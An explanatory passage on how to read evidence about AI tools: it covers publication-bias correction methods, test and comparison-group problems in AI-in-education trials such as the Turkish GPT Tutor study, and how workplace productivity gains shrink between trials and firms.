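Trim and fill uses the funnel plot to correct the average. The method removes the most extreme small studies from the side with more studies, recalculates the average, then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. In *Trim and fill*, Duval and Tweedie (2000) reported that the adjusted estimate was approximately correct. Later simulations were much less favorable. In the Data Colada example, where no studies were missing, trim and fill cut the average from 0.60 to 0.46.

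Trim and fill also tends to correct too little when studies really are missing, so a review that uses only this method has not really dealt with publication bias. The method assumes that the studies with the smallest effects went unpublished, but in practice selection usually depends on statistical significance. *Trim-and-Fill is Full of It (bias)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2014) found that the method left most of the bias in place in simulations of selection by significance, and that it performed poorly even when its own assumption held. The *Funnel Plot with Trim and Fill* documentation for metafor, a standard meta-analysis tool, recommends treating the result as a sensitivity check and not as a more valid estimate.

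PET-PEESE is a pair of regressions that use the same pattern to predict what an infinitely large study would find. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.3 average an SMD of 0.5, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.3. PET draws a straight line through these points and extends it to a standard error of zero, which gives 0.2. PEESE does the same with the square of the standard error and gives about 0.28. Reviewers usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET indicates a real effect, because PET tends to correct too much when there is one.

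Both regressions treat the whole slope as bias. If small studies have larger effects because they provide better training or support, PET-PEESE will remove a real benefit from the estimate. The prediction is also unreliable when there are few large studies, because the line then extends far beyond the data.

Selection models assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value. They estimate how much less likely nonsignificant results are to be published, and give more weight to those that were. If a nonsignificant study is only a quarter as likely to be published, each one in the sample represents roughly four that were conducted. A selection model can therefore allow small studies to have larger effects for reasons other than selective publication, provided the reviewers include those reasons in the model.

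However, the estimates depend on the assumed distribution of true effects. Most of the academic nudges had small effects and a few had very large ones, so a single bell curve fitted poorly and gave a biased average. DellaVigna and Linos used a mixture of two instead. Selection models also need some nonsignificant results. If hardly any were published, there is little information about how many are missing.

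Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines many models instead of relying on a single method. The models differ in whether they include an average effect and whether they include publication bias, and RoBMA weights each by how well it predicts the data. According to *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), a guide to a statistics program, the standard set includes six patterns of selection by p-value and regressions like PET and PEESE. Bartoš and colleagues used this approach to get their adjusted average of 0.196 for AI and learning.

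Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, compared the main methods on simulated literatures that other researchers had designed. The 95% intervals around unadjusted averages missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. For every method except RoBMA, corrected or not, a significant average was weak evidence of a real effect, because significant averages were nearly as common when the true average was zero. Bartoš also develops RoBMA, though using other people's simulations limited the scope for favoring it. RoBMA averages over models, which only helps if at least one of them is roughly right. If small studies have stronger treatments and no model allows for that, RoBMA can mistake their larger effects for bias too.

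Readers may need to know how much the true effects vary, even if the average has been corrected perfectly. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) used RoBMA on nudge studies, found an average effect of 0.04 and titled their article "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the same analysis implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, about three nudges in ten have an effect above 0.2. An average near zero is consistent with many useless nudges, some harmful ones and a fair number that work.

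### A literature where the correction changes little

The correction was small for research on generative AI in mathematics learning, unlike the corrections above. In the November 2026 version of the living meta-analysis *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues pooled 74 effects from 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average SMD was 0.52 (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72) before adjustment with RoBMA and 0.50 (0.00 to 0.72) after.

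As with the interval for AI and learning in general, the lower end is zero because RoBMA includes models with no average effect. Those models have only a 4% probability here, but that is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The values between 0.00 and 0.72 are not all about equally likely.

The evidence against publication bias is weak. Strohmaier and colleagues call it "anecdotal" because the analysis lowered the probability of bias only from 50% to 27%. They also left out theses, reports and other unpublished work, where null results are more likely to appear. In a broader review of generative AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Boolzen and colleagues (2026) found an adjusted average of only 0.076, although just four of their studies were about mathematics.

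Flaws in the studies themselves could also inflate the average, and correcting for missing studies would not remove that bias. Seventeen of the 37 studies did not randomize. The 12 that randomized individual students averaged 0.35, but there is too little data to show that study design explains the difference.

The effects also vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation between studies of 0.42. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in nine would be negative. The average effect was 0.68 where AI supplemented regular teaching and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested replacement. For a school choosing between those two uses, this difference matters much more than the change from 0.52 to 0.50.

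### Checking one published figure

Most of the checks on a single study require only its confidence interval and a calculator. Suppose a study with 30 people per group reports that an AI tool raised scores by an SMD of 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.11. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, 0.26. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the smallest significant result, 0.51. The reported effect is only just above this threshold, and a modest gain would be unlikely to reach significance in a study this size.

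The next step is to choose plausible true effects from other evidence, ideally large trials of similar tools. If there are none, *How big a sample do I need?*, a chapter in the textbook *Evaluating What Works*, notes that effect sizes for effective educational and therapeutic programs seldom exceed 0.3 or 0.4. If the true effect is 0.4, this study had 34% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.7. If it is 0.2, the power was 12% and the ratio 3.2. Using the study's own estimate of 0.6 would have given a reassuring 64% power and a ratio of 1.25.

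A reader can get a single best guess by averaging the study's result with the outside evidence, weighting each by one over its variance (the square of the result's standard error or of the outside evidence's standard deviation). If the true effects of similar tools average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best guess here is about 0.35, well below the headline estimate but above the 0.2 the reader would have expected without the study.

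The next step is to check for selection within the study. A plan registered before the data came in should name the main outcome and the sample size. Without one, the reader can count the outcomes, subgroups and AI models that the researchers could have reported. Even if a tool has no effect, five independent comparisons have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The study might also have gone unpublished if it had found nothing, so a funder that publishes all its trials gives more reason for trust than a developer that publishes some.

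Readers can check a pooled figure by seeing whether the largest studies agree with the average and whether the reviewers tried more than one type of correction. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) also includes a worst-case test that needs no estimate of how strong selection was. The reviewers discard the "affirmative" studies, which are those with significant results in the expected direction, and pool only the rest. If the average is still clearly positive, a preference for affirmative results cannot account for the whole effect. If it drops to zero, the effect may still be real, because the test discards the most favorable evidence.

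The same arithmetic works for ratios if the reader first takes the logarithm of each end of the interval, and it gives very different results for the two biology studies. In the laboratory trial, the risk ratio had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At that precision, the completion rate would have had to roughly triple to reach significance, so a significant positive result would almost certainly have exaggerated the effect. For the biology questions, the odds ratio was 4.16 with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and anything above about 1.6 would have been significant. Even if the true odds ratio were only 2, significant results would typically be around 2.2, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the large gain on these questions. If that gain overstates how much LLMs help novices, the cause is more likely to be the questions themselves or the resources available to the comparison group.

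## Checking the outcome measure and the comparison group

A large trial can still give a misleading figure if its test favors the people with the tool or if the comparison group had unusually little help. In education research, changing the test or the comparison group has turned large gains into losses for the same tool.

### Why researchers' own tests show larger effects

Cheung and Slavin found that effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Researchers who write their own tests might also deliver their programs better, so the tests may not be the cause of the difference. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) examined this possibility in a review that, according to the education site EdCentral, covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. Within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on tests made by researchers or developers.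 Neither the students nor the quality of delivery explained the gap. They concluded that the two kinds of test mostly measure different things.

Narrow tests can show larger effects than broad ones for a legitimate reason. A program that spends six weeks on fractions should raise scores more on a fractions test than on a general mathematics exam. If the comparison group also studied fractions, the fractions test is a fair way to compare how well the two groups learned them.

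The result is more troubling if the comparison group never studied the material. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, give the example of a Latin course. Students who take it will outscore other students on a Latin test, which shows only that they learned some Latin. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both groups.

Slavin and Madden looked for this problem in studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted. In five mathematics studies that used both kinds of test, the average effect was 0.43 on tests that favored the program and −0.03 on the others. In five reading studies, the averages were 0.52 and 0.06. The samples are small, and Slavin and Madden classified the tests themselves, but the gap is very large.

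They also count a test as unfair if it has an unusual format that only one group has practiced. For example, a test that students take by typing into a chat window would favor a group that had spent weeks working with a chatbot.

Researchers can also investigate the gap by comparing gains on individual questions. If a program improves a general skill, scores should rise by a similar amount on every question that tests it. If most of the gain comes from a few questions, the average depends heavily on which questions the study included.

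Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analyzed answers to individual test questions for 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials. The average effect size was about 0.10 on independently developed tests and 0.24 on tests the researchers developed themselves. Effects varied twice as much from question to question on the researchers' tests, and tests with more variation had larger average effects. Accounting for this variation reduced the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.14 to 0.12, so it explained only about 15% of the gap.

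Gilbert and Soland suggest that researchers try to choose questions the program will affect but can't fully predict which ones those are. In one vocabulary trial, the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.5, even though the program had not directly taught that word. In another trial they discuss, removing one question cut the effect by 40%.

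Most of the gap remains unexplained. Few of the trials used both kinds of test, so other differences between trials may account for some of the gap. Uneven effects can also occur without any flaw in the test, because a fair test may include questions on topics the program barely covered.

Independent tests are rare in research on AI and learning. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary that examined the studies behind two recent meta-analyses, found that only 12% used standardized achievement tests and only 10% measured real-life outcomes such as course grades. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between types of measure. The difference may be smaller for generative AI, or there may have been too few independent tests to detect it.

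### Performance with the tool and skill without it

Some studies let one group use AI during the final test. That makes sense for measuring productivity at work, but not for measuring learning.

The Turkish mathematics trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed measured both. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, assigned about 50 high school classes to three groups. One practiced with only a textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

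In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced, then took a closed-book exam without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each AI group's score here is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
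|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, GPT Base lowered scores by 17%, while GPT Tutor had no significant effect. The exam was fair in Slavin and Madden's sense, because each question resembled a practice problem that all three groups had time to work on.

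The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, exam scores should have fallen most on the topics it often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, the most common kind, and concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would probably raise practice scores further but wouldn't stop students from copying the answers.

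*Looking Beyond the Hype* (Bauer, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for writing. Students who revised their work with ChatGPT improved it more than students who had a human expert, other writing tools or no help. But they learned no more about the subject than the other groups did.

Some meta-analyses mix measures of what people learned with measures of how well they perform while using AI. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the studies behind two prominent meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education, by Deng and colleagues and by Wang and Fan. The ChatGPT group could use the chatbot during the final test in 7 of 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues and 8 of 46 from Wang and Fan. In one study, students with ChatGPT used it to translate a text while the control group translated by hand. This measures how well people translate with ChatGPT,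 but not whether it taught them to translate.

### When speed, quality and completion disagree

Even if people will always have the tool, researchers still have to choose which outcome to measure. Bauer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students used either ChatGPT or a search engine to research nanoparticles in sunscreen. ChatGPT made the work less mentally demanding, but the students who used it gave weaker arguments afterward. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper covered by FutureEd, raises the same concern about schoolwork, although it does not settle how much harm AI does.

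Measuring partial progress can also give a different impression of AI's benefit than measuring completion. Suppose a procedure has four steps, and people stop at the first one they fail. Without AI, they have a 70% chance of passing each of the first three steps and a 10% chance of passing the last. AI raises the chance for each of the first three steps to 90% but does not help with the last.

The average number of steps completed rises from 1.6 to 2.5, a large gain, while the share of people who finish rises from about 3% to 7%. In a trial with 75 people per group, that would be about three people finishing compared with five or six, far too few to rule out chance. Using the same data, one team could report a substantial improvement in steps and another no significant difference in completion. Completion is the better outcome measure if an unfinished procedure is worthless, but the number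 of steps also matters if someone else can take over where the first person stopped.

Speed can be misleading if researchers time only the people who finish. Suppose 50 of 100 people finish a task without AI, taking 40 minutes on average. With AI, the same 50 finish in 35 minutes, and another 30 who would have failed now finish in 60. The average time among finishers rises from 40 minutes to about 44, so the tool seems to slow people down even though nobody did worse. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of all participants who finish within a fixed time and meet a minimum standard of quality.

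### What the comparison group had instead

A study that compares AI with no help shows only whether the tool has any effect. Bauer and colleagues argue that such comparisons become less informative once researchers know that a type of support works. For example, few people doubt that feedback helps students, so a school needs to know whether AI feedback is better or cheaper than what it already has.

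The measured benefit of intelligent tutoring systems depends on what they are compared with. According to Bauer and colleagues, meta-analyses find medium to large benefits over studying without support, small to medium benefits over simpler teaching software, and no significant difference from human tutoring or small-group teaching.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints from ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors and with no help, testing 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help, a significant difference. The gains were also larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the tutors' hints, but that difference was not significant. The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because a study with 274 people spread across 12 combinations of help and subject could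 easily miss a real difference.

A change of comparison group can reverse a result. One reading study that Slavin and Madden examined tested Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to recognize the separate sounds in words. On the same tests, children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had no lessons in that skill, but 0.46 lower than children whose teachers taught them the same material.

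Which figure is relevant depends on what a school would do without the software. A school that would otherwise not teach the skill has some reason to look at the first, while a school with teachers ready to teach it needs the second. The best alternative in principle isn't always available. Few schools can give every student a human tutor, so an AI tutor that falls short of one could still be a large improvement.

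### When the teaching changes along with the tool

Education researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether technology itself improves learning, or whether the gains come from the teaching methods introduced with it. Suppose students with ChatGPT get feedback on every draft while students without it get none. If the first group writes better essays, the cause could be ChatGPT or the feedback, which a teacher could also have given.

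Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause*, argue that a study is interpretable only if it describes precisely what the ChatGPT group did, describes precisely what the comparison group did, and uses an outcome that validly measures learning. They checked some of the studies behind the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which reported an average effect of 0.70, and found that only a small minority met all three requirements.

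Lawson and colleagues, including Weidlich, then checked both meta-analyses in full. They counted the teaching methods as matched if both groups received the same general kind of help. For instance, if ChatGPT gave one group feedback, the other group also had to get some feedback, though it could come from a teacher.

| Were the teaching methods matched? | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
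|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 4 |
| No | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information to tell | 33 | 25 |

In the first meta-analysis, 18 of the 19 clear mismatches favored the ChatGPT group, as did 16 of the 17 in the second. About 60% of comparisons gave too little information to tell whether both groups had spent the same time learning.

Lawson and colleagues also looked at the comparisons from Deng and colleagues that directly measured learning. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 27 of them, but only one of those clearly matched the groups on teaching methods, practice and time. However, none of the nine comparisons that found no difference clearly matched the groups. The audit therefore shows that these studies can't isolate ChatGPT's contribution, but it doesn't show that the mismatches caused the gains. Weidlich and colleagues likewise say that the published averages could be too high or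 too low.

A school that would adopt ChatGPT together with the new lessons has good reason to test the two as a package. But it would also want to know whether the lessons work as well without ChatGPT, because if they do, it might not need to pay for the tool.

The journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on April 22, 2026. Wang and Fan had pooled 51 studies, reported an average effect of 0.867 on learning performance, and recommended wide use of ChatGPT in schools. According to Government Technology (2026), the retraction notice cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without giving specific examples. TechSpot reports that, according to the publisher, Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction.

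Critics had been more specific. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a preprint that urged the editors to consider retraction, describes numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting and faulty analysis. Lawson and colleagues checked the 20 articles that Deng and colleagues had not included and found that one duplicated another, one had been retracted, one did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis.

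The published reason for the retraction concerns the synthesis, so it does not invalidate the studies in the 51 articles. Deng and colleagues also used 31 of those articles. The studies need to be assessed separately, and most of their comparisons with other teaching are still hard to interpret.

### When participants know who has the AI

People in an AI trial almost always know whether they have AI, unlike patients in many drug trials, who don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Knowing this can affect the result even if the tool does nothing.

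Expectancy effects can go in either direction. People may work harder because a new tool excites them, or they may trust it too much and stop checking their work. People without AI may become discouraged or try to prove they don't need it. Teachers and graders may also expect the AI group to do better and treat it differently.

People's reports of their own progress are especially prone to error. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than the textbook group, although they had not. Students with GPT Base did worse but did not think so. The developers in METR's first trial made a similar mistake about their speed. Yet about a fifth of the comparisons that Lawson and colleagues examined did not measure learning directly, and many of these relied on students' own ratings of their learning, confidence or motivation.

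Test scores are a safer outcome measure, though they still depend on effort. Bastani and colleagues hired independent graders to limit the influence of teachers' expectations. Practice and exam scores also counted toward final grades, so students in every group had a reason to try.

Comparing two versions of an AI tool does more to control for participants' expectations. Both AI groups in the Turkish trial had laptops and GPT-4, and neither could see the researchers' instructions to the model. Knowing that they had AI is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT Tutor users scored 0.645 in practice and GPT Base users only 0.421. Students could still notice whether they were getting hints or answers, so their expectations may have differed somewhat. The comparison also measures the benefit of a better design rather than of having AI at all.

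### When a broad test misses a real gain

Independent tests are not always better. They usually cover a whole subject, so they can miss a real improvement in one part of it.

Suppose a program raises the share of fractions questions that students answer correctly from 50% to 75%. On a 20-question fractions test, the average number of correct answers rises by five. If the standard deviation is five questions, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 1.0. On a 40-question mathematics exam with four questions on fractions, the average rises by one. If the standard deviation is eight questions, the SMD is 0.125. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a trial that randomized individual students would need fewer than 20 students per group with the fractions test and about 1,000 per group with the exam.

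Sims, Anders and colleagues argue in *Experimental education research* that small effects are a serious problem for large trials, which are often too imprecise to tell an effect of 0.10 from zero. The median effect is 0.10 on broad tests and 0.17 on narrow ones. Sims and colleagues recommend using most randomized trials to test theories of how students learn, with outcomes closely tied to the theory.

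For example, one experiment trained undergraduates to explain mathematical proofs to themselves as they read. They scored 0.95 standard deviations higher than a control group on a comprehension test written by the researchers. This is good evidence that self-explanation helps students understand proofs, but it does not show that the training is worth its cost or works better than other methods.

A narrow test can still be fair if both groups studied the material. Teachers designed the exam in the Turkish trial to match the practice problems, and it detected harm that a general mathematics test might well have missed. A strict rule against narrow tests would discard such evidence. For example, one What Works Clearinghouse protocol excludes quiz and exam scores within a course, so it would probably exclude this exam.

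It is better to use both kinds of test and report the results separately. If students gain on a fair narrow test but not on a broad one, the tool probably taught them something, though a school should not expect its overall results to rise much.

### One experiment, six headlines

The results for GPT Base can support six different headlines, depending on the outcome and the comparison group. The combined score here weights practice and the exam equally, as a school might when it grades both coursework and exams.

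| Outcome | GPT Base compared with textbook and notes | GPT Base compared with GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with AI | 48% higher | 35% lower |
| Exam score, without AI | 17% lower | 16% lower |
| Combined score | 14% higher | 28% lower |

Bastani and colleagues published the 48% and 17% figures, and the other figures are calculated from the average scores. A company selling the chatbot could accurately advertise a 48% improvement. A school that looked only at combined grades would see a 14% gain and might not notice that its students had learned less mathematics. If the school had already decided to let students practice with AI, it would be more useful to compare GPT Base with GPT Tutor, and GPT Base does worse than GPT Tutor on all three outcomes.

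## Following the effect from access to use to finished work

Even a fair test against a suitable comparison group shows only what a tool does for people who use it on the tested task. Employers usually see a smaller benefit because some staff ignore the tool, others use it badly or for only a small part of their work, and someone has to check its output. The time people save may also not lead to more finished work. Together these losses make up dilution, and researchers can often measure each one separately.

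### The arithmetic

Suppose an AI tool halves the time for certain tasks, those tasks fill 30% of the working week, and 60% of staff use the tool. Total working time falls by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%, even though the tool still saves 50% on those tasks, as it did in the trial. If it did them instantly, the firm would still save only 18%.

Multiplying averages like this assumes that users and non-users have equally suitable work. In practice, people with more to gain are more likely to take up a tool. If suitable tasks fill 40% of the week for users and 15% for non-users, the average is still 30%, but the saving rises to 12%.

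The slowest step in the process then limits how much the saved time raises output. With 9% less work per job, staff could complete about 10% more jobs. If a manager has to approve each one and can handle only 3% more, finished work rises by 3%. Shortages of materials or equipment have the same effect. Turnaround times can also improve less than expected. If an application takes two days to draft and waits eight days for approval, halving the drafting time shortens the total from ten days to nine.

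### Who uses the tool, and on what

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. More than 90% of this group tried it, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's habits before the trial, perhaps because some firms offered more training or encouragement.

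Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. The ratio of these two savings implies that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Email takes up 29% of a 40-hour week, so the saving across everyone offered Copilot is 0.29 × 0.31 × 0.36, or about 3% of the week. The estimate for regular users may be somewhat high because it credits them with the whole saving, and occasional users may have saved time too.

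Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week in longer blocks without email, but they did not complete significantly more documents. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, could not see what else people did with the time. The trial covers Copilot's first year on the market, so the usage figures are now mainly of historical interest.

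The gain also depends on who uses the tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by Alex Imas last updated in March 2026, reports that agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour on average, and that less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%. The most skilled agents gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. A pilot with new recruits could therefore show twice the gain that the firm would get from its whole staff.

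Part of this difference may come from how often people follow the AI's advice. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%. If each suggestion helped both groups equally, the strongest agents would gain a little under half as much as the weakest. The gap in gains at the software firm was much wider, so skilled agents there probably also gained less from each suggestion. Training could recover some of the loss if skilled staff are ignoring good advice, but not if the advice only covers what they already know.

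People also have to choose the right tasks for AI. In a 2023 experiment that Imas reviews, consultants using GPT-4 finished 25% faster on tasks the model could do well. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers. Current models can do far more than GPT-4 could, but users still have to judge which tasks a model can do reliably.

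### How well people use it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge reached the person using it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

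| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss arose partly because participants left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of what was needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also misunderstood some messages and gave inconsistent advice.

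The second loss happened because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people using LLMs. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. The worse result at naming conditions suggests that the chatbots replaced something that worked better, such as a web search, since ignoring them would have made no difference.

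Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with an LLM were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone outperformed the doctors using it. Novices answering biology questions have also scored below the models they were using.

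Developers can't easily estimate this loss without recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real users. The trial is limited because participants were acting out symptoms they did not have and the three models are now old. A newer model that asked better questions might prevent much of the first loss, but testing this would require a new trial.

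### What checking costs

Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes to write without AI. With AI, drafting takes 10 minutes and checking takes 8. One draft in five is so poor that the writer starts again without AI, which adds an average of 6 minutes per letter. The total is 24 minutes, a saving of 20%, whereas counting only drafting time would give 67%. If two drafts in five were unusable, there would be no saving.

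AI may also create extra work for people who don't use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, journalism and teaching. Among chatbot users, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where employers did nothing to promote it, and roughly 17% where employers promoted it. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

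These side effects can bias a comparison between users and non-users. If AI slows down non-users, users will look more productive even if they have gained nothing.

### Whether the saved time reaches output or pay

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked their survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT. After its release, earnings and hours changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers were not randomly assigned to use chatbots, so this conclusion assumes that earnings and hours in the two groups would have changed similarly without them.

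The saved time seems to have gone mostly into other work. 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks, although people may be reluctant to admit to breaks.

Output can change even when pay and hours do not. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3% and found that little of the benefit reached wages. If workers received a tenth of a 3% gain, their pay would rise by 0.3%, far too little for this study to detect. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they could not check whether employers produced or earned more. These results are very useful to an official worried about wages or job losses, but an employer deciding whether chatbots are worth their cost needs a measure of output.

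### What the average across studies says about setting

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled 45 studies of generative AI on work tasks and found an average productivity gain of about 17%. Forty-one of the studies gave results that could be expressed as percentages. Twenty of the studies state a percentage in their abstracts, and those headline figures average about 33%.

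The pooled figure also depends on how publication bias is corrected. Of the two regressions described earlier, PET cuts it to 7.4%, while PEESE leaves it at 16.7%. Coupé and Wu prefer the higher figure because they still found an effect with PET.

They also report larger partial correlations between AI use and productivity in experiments than in quasi-experiments, which rely on events such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT instead of random assignment. In percentage terms, however, gains were about one point smaller in experiments, a difference well within chance. The two measures can disagree because a correlation, like an SMD, shrinks when productivity varies more for other reasons, as it tends to in ordinary workplaces.

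Neither result shows how much the effect shrinks outside controlled studies. Coupé and Wu did not separate controlled studies from field trials, and the experiments they cover include both short assigned tasks and the six-month Copilot trial. To measure how setting changes the effect, a reviewer would have to sort the same studies by where people worked and who chose the tasks.

The 17% is also a gain on particular tasks. Coupé and Wu warn against reading it as a 17% fall in the demand for labor, because AI cannot speed up every task in a job. A 17% rise in output per hour cuts the time for a task by about 15%. If those tasks fill 30% of the week and 60% of staff use AI, the saving is about 2.6% of total staff time. This estimate may be too low, because the results from some of the pooled field trials already include people who ignored the tool, so multiplying by 60% partly adjusts for non-users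 twice.

### Why field effects can grow

Firms can also change the job itself, which the arithmetic so far has held fixed. Suppose the firm in the first example reorganizes so that AI helps with 50% of the work and 90% of staff use it. With the same 50% saving on each task, the total saving rises from 9% to 22.5%, even though the tool has not improved. If the firm can drop a step altogether, the gain on that part of the work could exceed any gain measured in a trial of the old procedure.

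A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much a redesign can achieve. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Gommers and colleagues (2026), whose results Imas summarizes, compared this with AI-supported screening in a randomized trial of 105,934 women. With AI, the number of readings fell by 44%, from about two per woman to just over one, and screening detected 29% more cancers. If the AI had only advised the same two radiologists, it would not have saved any readings.

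Employers can also increase use. In Denmark, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work where the employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged use, provided a chatbot and offered training. Daily use was four times as common in the second group. These are correlations, and even workplaces with all three measures showed no detectable effect on pay or employment.

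Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), also covered in Imas's review, used data from more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4% on average. Each additional percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the gain. This is some evidence that training matters, but a firm should not expect that return, because the estimate is larger than the average effect itself and firms that spend heavily on training may also be better managed.

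Economists call the delay between adopting a technology and benefiting from it the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on training and reorganization, which can lower measured productivity, and the gains come later. A trial during the dip would understate the eventual effect. But a trial would also find a small early effect if the tool were never going to help much.

AI may also lead people to do work they would not have done before. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, mostly because of new authors, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could still benefit from the wider choice. A trial that timed established authors would have missed both changes. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and those who switched had earnings growth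 12 percentage points higher than other employees. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, or they may have turned to chatbots for help just after changing jobs.

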